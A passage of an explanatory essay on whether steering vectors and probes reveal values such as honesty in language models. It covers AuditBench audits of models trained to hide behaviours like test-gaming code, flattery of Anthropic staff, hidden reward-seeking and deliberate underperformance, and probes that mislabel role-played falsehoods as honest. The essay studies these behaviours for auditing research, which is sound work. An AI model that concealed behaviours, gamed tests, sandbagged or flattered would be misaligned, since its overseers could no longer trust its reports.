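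Yu and colleagues then steered 14 models and measured their ratings on a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the ratings rose or fell roughly in proportion to the steering strength. Steering also shifted the models' answers about general human values and political ideology. The researchers see these shifts as a sign of shared structure, because the same concerns are correlated in people. The shifts also mean that steering with "authority" changes more than attitudes to authority.

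The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since they extracted their directions differently and measured different outcomes. A probe shows that a researcher can read information from the activations. Both studies add to this by using steering to test whether changing the activations in that direction changes what the model does. But Yu and colleagues measured only questionnaire ratings, which often fail to predict behaviour. Their results show that the directions affect how a model talks about morality, but don't establish that moral considerations influence its behaviour.

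In a version of the trading experiment with written reasoning, the charter model often used the charter to narrow down its options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model failed to recall some of the rules or recalled them but didn't follow them.

### Which direction causes the honesty?

To show that a direction explains an adapter's honesty, a researcher can steer the base model along that direction, and reset the adapted model's activation along it to the base model's value. Random directions of the same length should have much less effect in both cases.

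These tests might succeed even if the explanation is wrong. Zeng and colleagues cite a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that steering vectors are not identifiable, which means that behaviour alone doesn't determine one correct vector. For example, Soligo and colleagues' two vectors both caused misalignment, although the cosine similarity between them was only 0.04. The best reply is that a causal claim doesn't require a unique vector, because different vectors can each cause the same behaviour.

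A bigger difficulty is that all three honest adapters could work through the same honesty direction. The approval adapter might make the model first work out that the user wants the truth, and then activate the direction that the rule adapter activates immediately. Resetting that direction would make all three models less honest, so the test would succeed for each of them and wouldn't distinguish between them.

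A better experiment would intervene on the suspected reason for being honest. The researcher could find a direction for "this answer will please the user" in the base model, then reverse it in each adapted model on ordinary prompts. The model with the approval adapter should become less honest, while the other two should change much less. For the topic adapter, the researcher could copy the part of the activation that represents the topic from a medical prompt into a gardening prompt. If the model then becomes honest about gardening, its honesty depends on the topic. Such edits can disrupt unrelated processing, so the researcher would also have to make them in a model with a control adapter.

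### Does the direction keep its meaning?

A direction that tracks honesty in short test prompts may track something else in a long conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to score whether a yes-or-no answer was factual. They summarised its performance as a margin:

margin = sum over questions of (score of the correct answer − score of the wrong answer)

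If the correct answer to a question scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the question adds −3, so the probe now classifies the wrong answer as the factual one.

Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving it a few examples turned the margin negative. A probe for ethics flipped too. The probes might only have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers trained a more robust factuality probe on data that included opposite-day prompts. During a conversation about machine consciousness, this probe's margin still became negative on questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences. The same happened in a role-play about spiritual powers.

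Replaying a conversation that another model had written produced similar changes. A story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect. Steering along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a role and its representations change to fit. If so, an "honesty" direction might track what the model's current character would sincerely assert, and a monitor using it could label false statements as honest when the model is playing a mystic.

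In the direction's defence, answers to general science questions stayed mostly on the correct side throughout the longer conversations. The directions can also predict something about new situations. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested this with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They trained copies of four base models on one value at a time and measured how the training changed their choices on the others, using scenarios in which two values conflict. When training increased a value, they calculated

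transfer = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model's score for fairness rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after training on honesty, the transfer is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5.

Before this training, the researchers had made a vector for each value from the base model's activations. Pairs of values with more similar vectors tended to show more transfer, with a rank correlation of up to 0.45. Similarity between the values' written descriptions gave a correlation of only 0.05, and the highest that any such measure could have reached was about 0.89. The vectors are therefore much more informative than the descriptions about behaviour in new situations, but not enough to reliably predict how a particular adapter will generalise.

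The topic adapter raises a related question, because honesty and topic always went together in its training data. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) provides a test for situations like this. The model is given examples in which a user always prefers, say, a formal option that avoids harm over an informal one that is fair. The styles are then swapped, and the model has to predict whether the user will choose the informal option that avoids harm or the formal one that is fair.

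Across nine models, only 30% of predictions followed the value, when guessing would have given 50%. Telling the models to generalise the value raised the share, but it stayed below 50%. The models were making predictions about a user from examples in a prompt, so the test doesn't show what an adapter would learn. It does suggest that the topic adapter is a serious possibility, since models can follow the shallow pattern even when a deeper one fits the examples equally well.

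The same swap would work on adapters. A researcher could train one adapter on honest medical answers and dishonest gardening answers, and another on the reverse, then extract an "honesty" direction from each. If the direction reverses when the topics are swapped, it represents the topic. To test the premise more fully, the researcher should also extract the direction late in a long conversation, in another language and while the model is using tools, and check that steering with it has the same effect.

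### Investigators who don't know the answer

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew what they had trained and looked for it. AuditBench is a harder test because its investigator has to discover the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of the 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They then trained each version not to confess, again in two ways, using either supervised fine-tuning on replies that concealed the behaviour or KTO, which also penalised confessions.

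The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always talk to the target model, and usually had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and only one had to be right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
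| Many samples of the target writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many replies with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools don't look inside the model. In each case, another language model writes a wide range of inputs and the agent reads what the target does with them. (Shenoy and colleagues' figure of 59% for their introspection adapter comes from a separate study, so comparing it directly with these is risky.)

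Internal tools sometimes worked better than ordinary conversation with the model, but they did not beat the best ways of talking to it. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had only the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained with example conversations, and they lowered success by three or four points on models trained with KTO.

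One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and conversation alone revealed this in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which found features related to AI governance, raised the number to 8, and an activation oracle raised it to 14. But supplying the openings of many replies did slightly better, with 15.

The agent also sometimes failed when its tool had given it useful evidence. One hidden behaviour was to write code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder gave a good clue by finding features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. When the agent had a basic tool for continuing raw text, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of runs. Steering towards honesty misled the agent by making models claim misalignment they didn't have. A stronger agent would probably make better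 use of the clues, so the low scores partly reflect this agent's limits.

Human investigators have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams found a model's hidden reward-seeking objective. In another exercise that year, by Taylor and colleagues, conversation alone wasn't enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

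AuditBench gives an investigator credit for naming a model's behaviour. This would be too easy for the three honest adapters, because "the model tells the truth" would correctly describe all of them in most conversations. The closest case in AuditBench is a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. No internal tool helped the investigating agent find this behaviour. When the agent could see the model write users' messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic.

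Investigators auditing the honest adapters should therefore have to predict how each model will behave in new situations, such as those in the lower rows of the first table. An investigator who understands the approval adapter should be able to predict when a model using it will lie.

### What would count as a value?

Suppose a direction passes all these tests. Whether the model then has a value depends on what we require of one.

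On a behavioural view, a model's value is nothing more than a direction that predicts and controls what the model does across a wide range of situations. We also infer people's values largely from what they do, and a stricter standard might be impossible for any experiment to meet. The results of Liu and colleagues partly support this view. The vectors predicted effects that the values' descriptions did not. Different models also arranged the 66 values in similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.84, so the vectors look more like a general feature of language models than an accident of one network.

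On the opposing view, a value must be stable under pressure and on reflection. Liu and colleagues adopt the psychologist Milton Rokeach's definition of values as standards that guide action, which are most apparent when challenged. Ashkinaze and colleagues draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished between wanting something and wanting to want it. A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish they didn't. The craving predicts and controls much of their behaviour, but it would be odd to call smoking one of their values.

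Few adapter studies have tested for this kind of stability. Maiya and colleagues told their models to break character, but this mainly tested whether a manner of speaking would persist. The trading experiment came closer by raising the cost of following the charter. When its adapter had learned only from examples that fitted both motives, the charter model kept following the charter as the cost rose. After training with the 164 profit-seeking examples, it followed the charter much less often as the cost rose.

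Liu and colleagues tested another kind of pressure by training 64 versions of Qwen3-8B on sets of six values, inserting a reply that violated those values into the conversation, and checking whether the model returned to them. Models whose six values had more similar vectors tended to be more resistant (a correlation of 0.43), while the similarity of the written descriptions predicted little. So the behavioural view can explain some of the stability that its opponents ask for.

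Further training is also a form of pressure. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven methods that train a model to answer consistently to 108 model organisms. The training generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy. The approval adapter might therefore be the most durable of the three honest adapters, but durability alone wouldn't make honesty its value.

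Reflection is harder to test, because a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. The models appealed more to duties and rights when they reasoned before deciding, and more to consequences when they explained their decisions afterwards. An honest model's answer to why it told the truth would therefore be weak evidence of its actual reason, and the model with the approval adapter would presumably give whichever reason it expected people to like.

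A better test would let each adapted model choose the examples for its next round of training, some of which reward flattering lies. The researcher would vary which choice they seemed to want. A model that kept choosing honest examples whatever the researcher seemed to want would be doing something like endorsing its honesty.

I think the requirement of stability under pressure is fair, and the behavioural view can be extended to include it if the situations a direction has to cover include hostile ones and ones where acting on a value means giving something up. The requirement of reflection seems too strong. A young child can value a sibling's happiness without ever having considered whether to, so a model that fails a test of reflection might still have the value.

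By this combined standard, the model with the rule adapter values honesty if it stays honest when a lie would be easier or more welcome. The model with the approval adapter may have come to value approval instead. The honesty of the model with the topic adapter is probably better described as a habit, unless something about medicine and money explains why the model is honest only on those topics.
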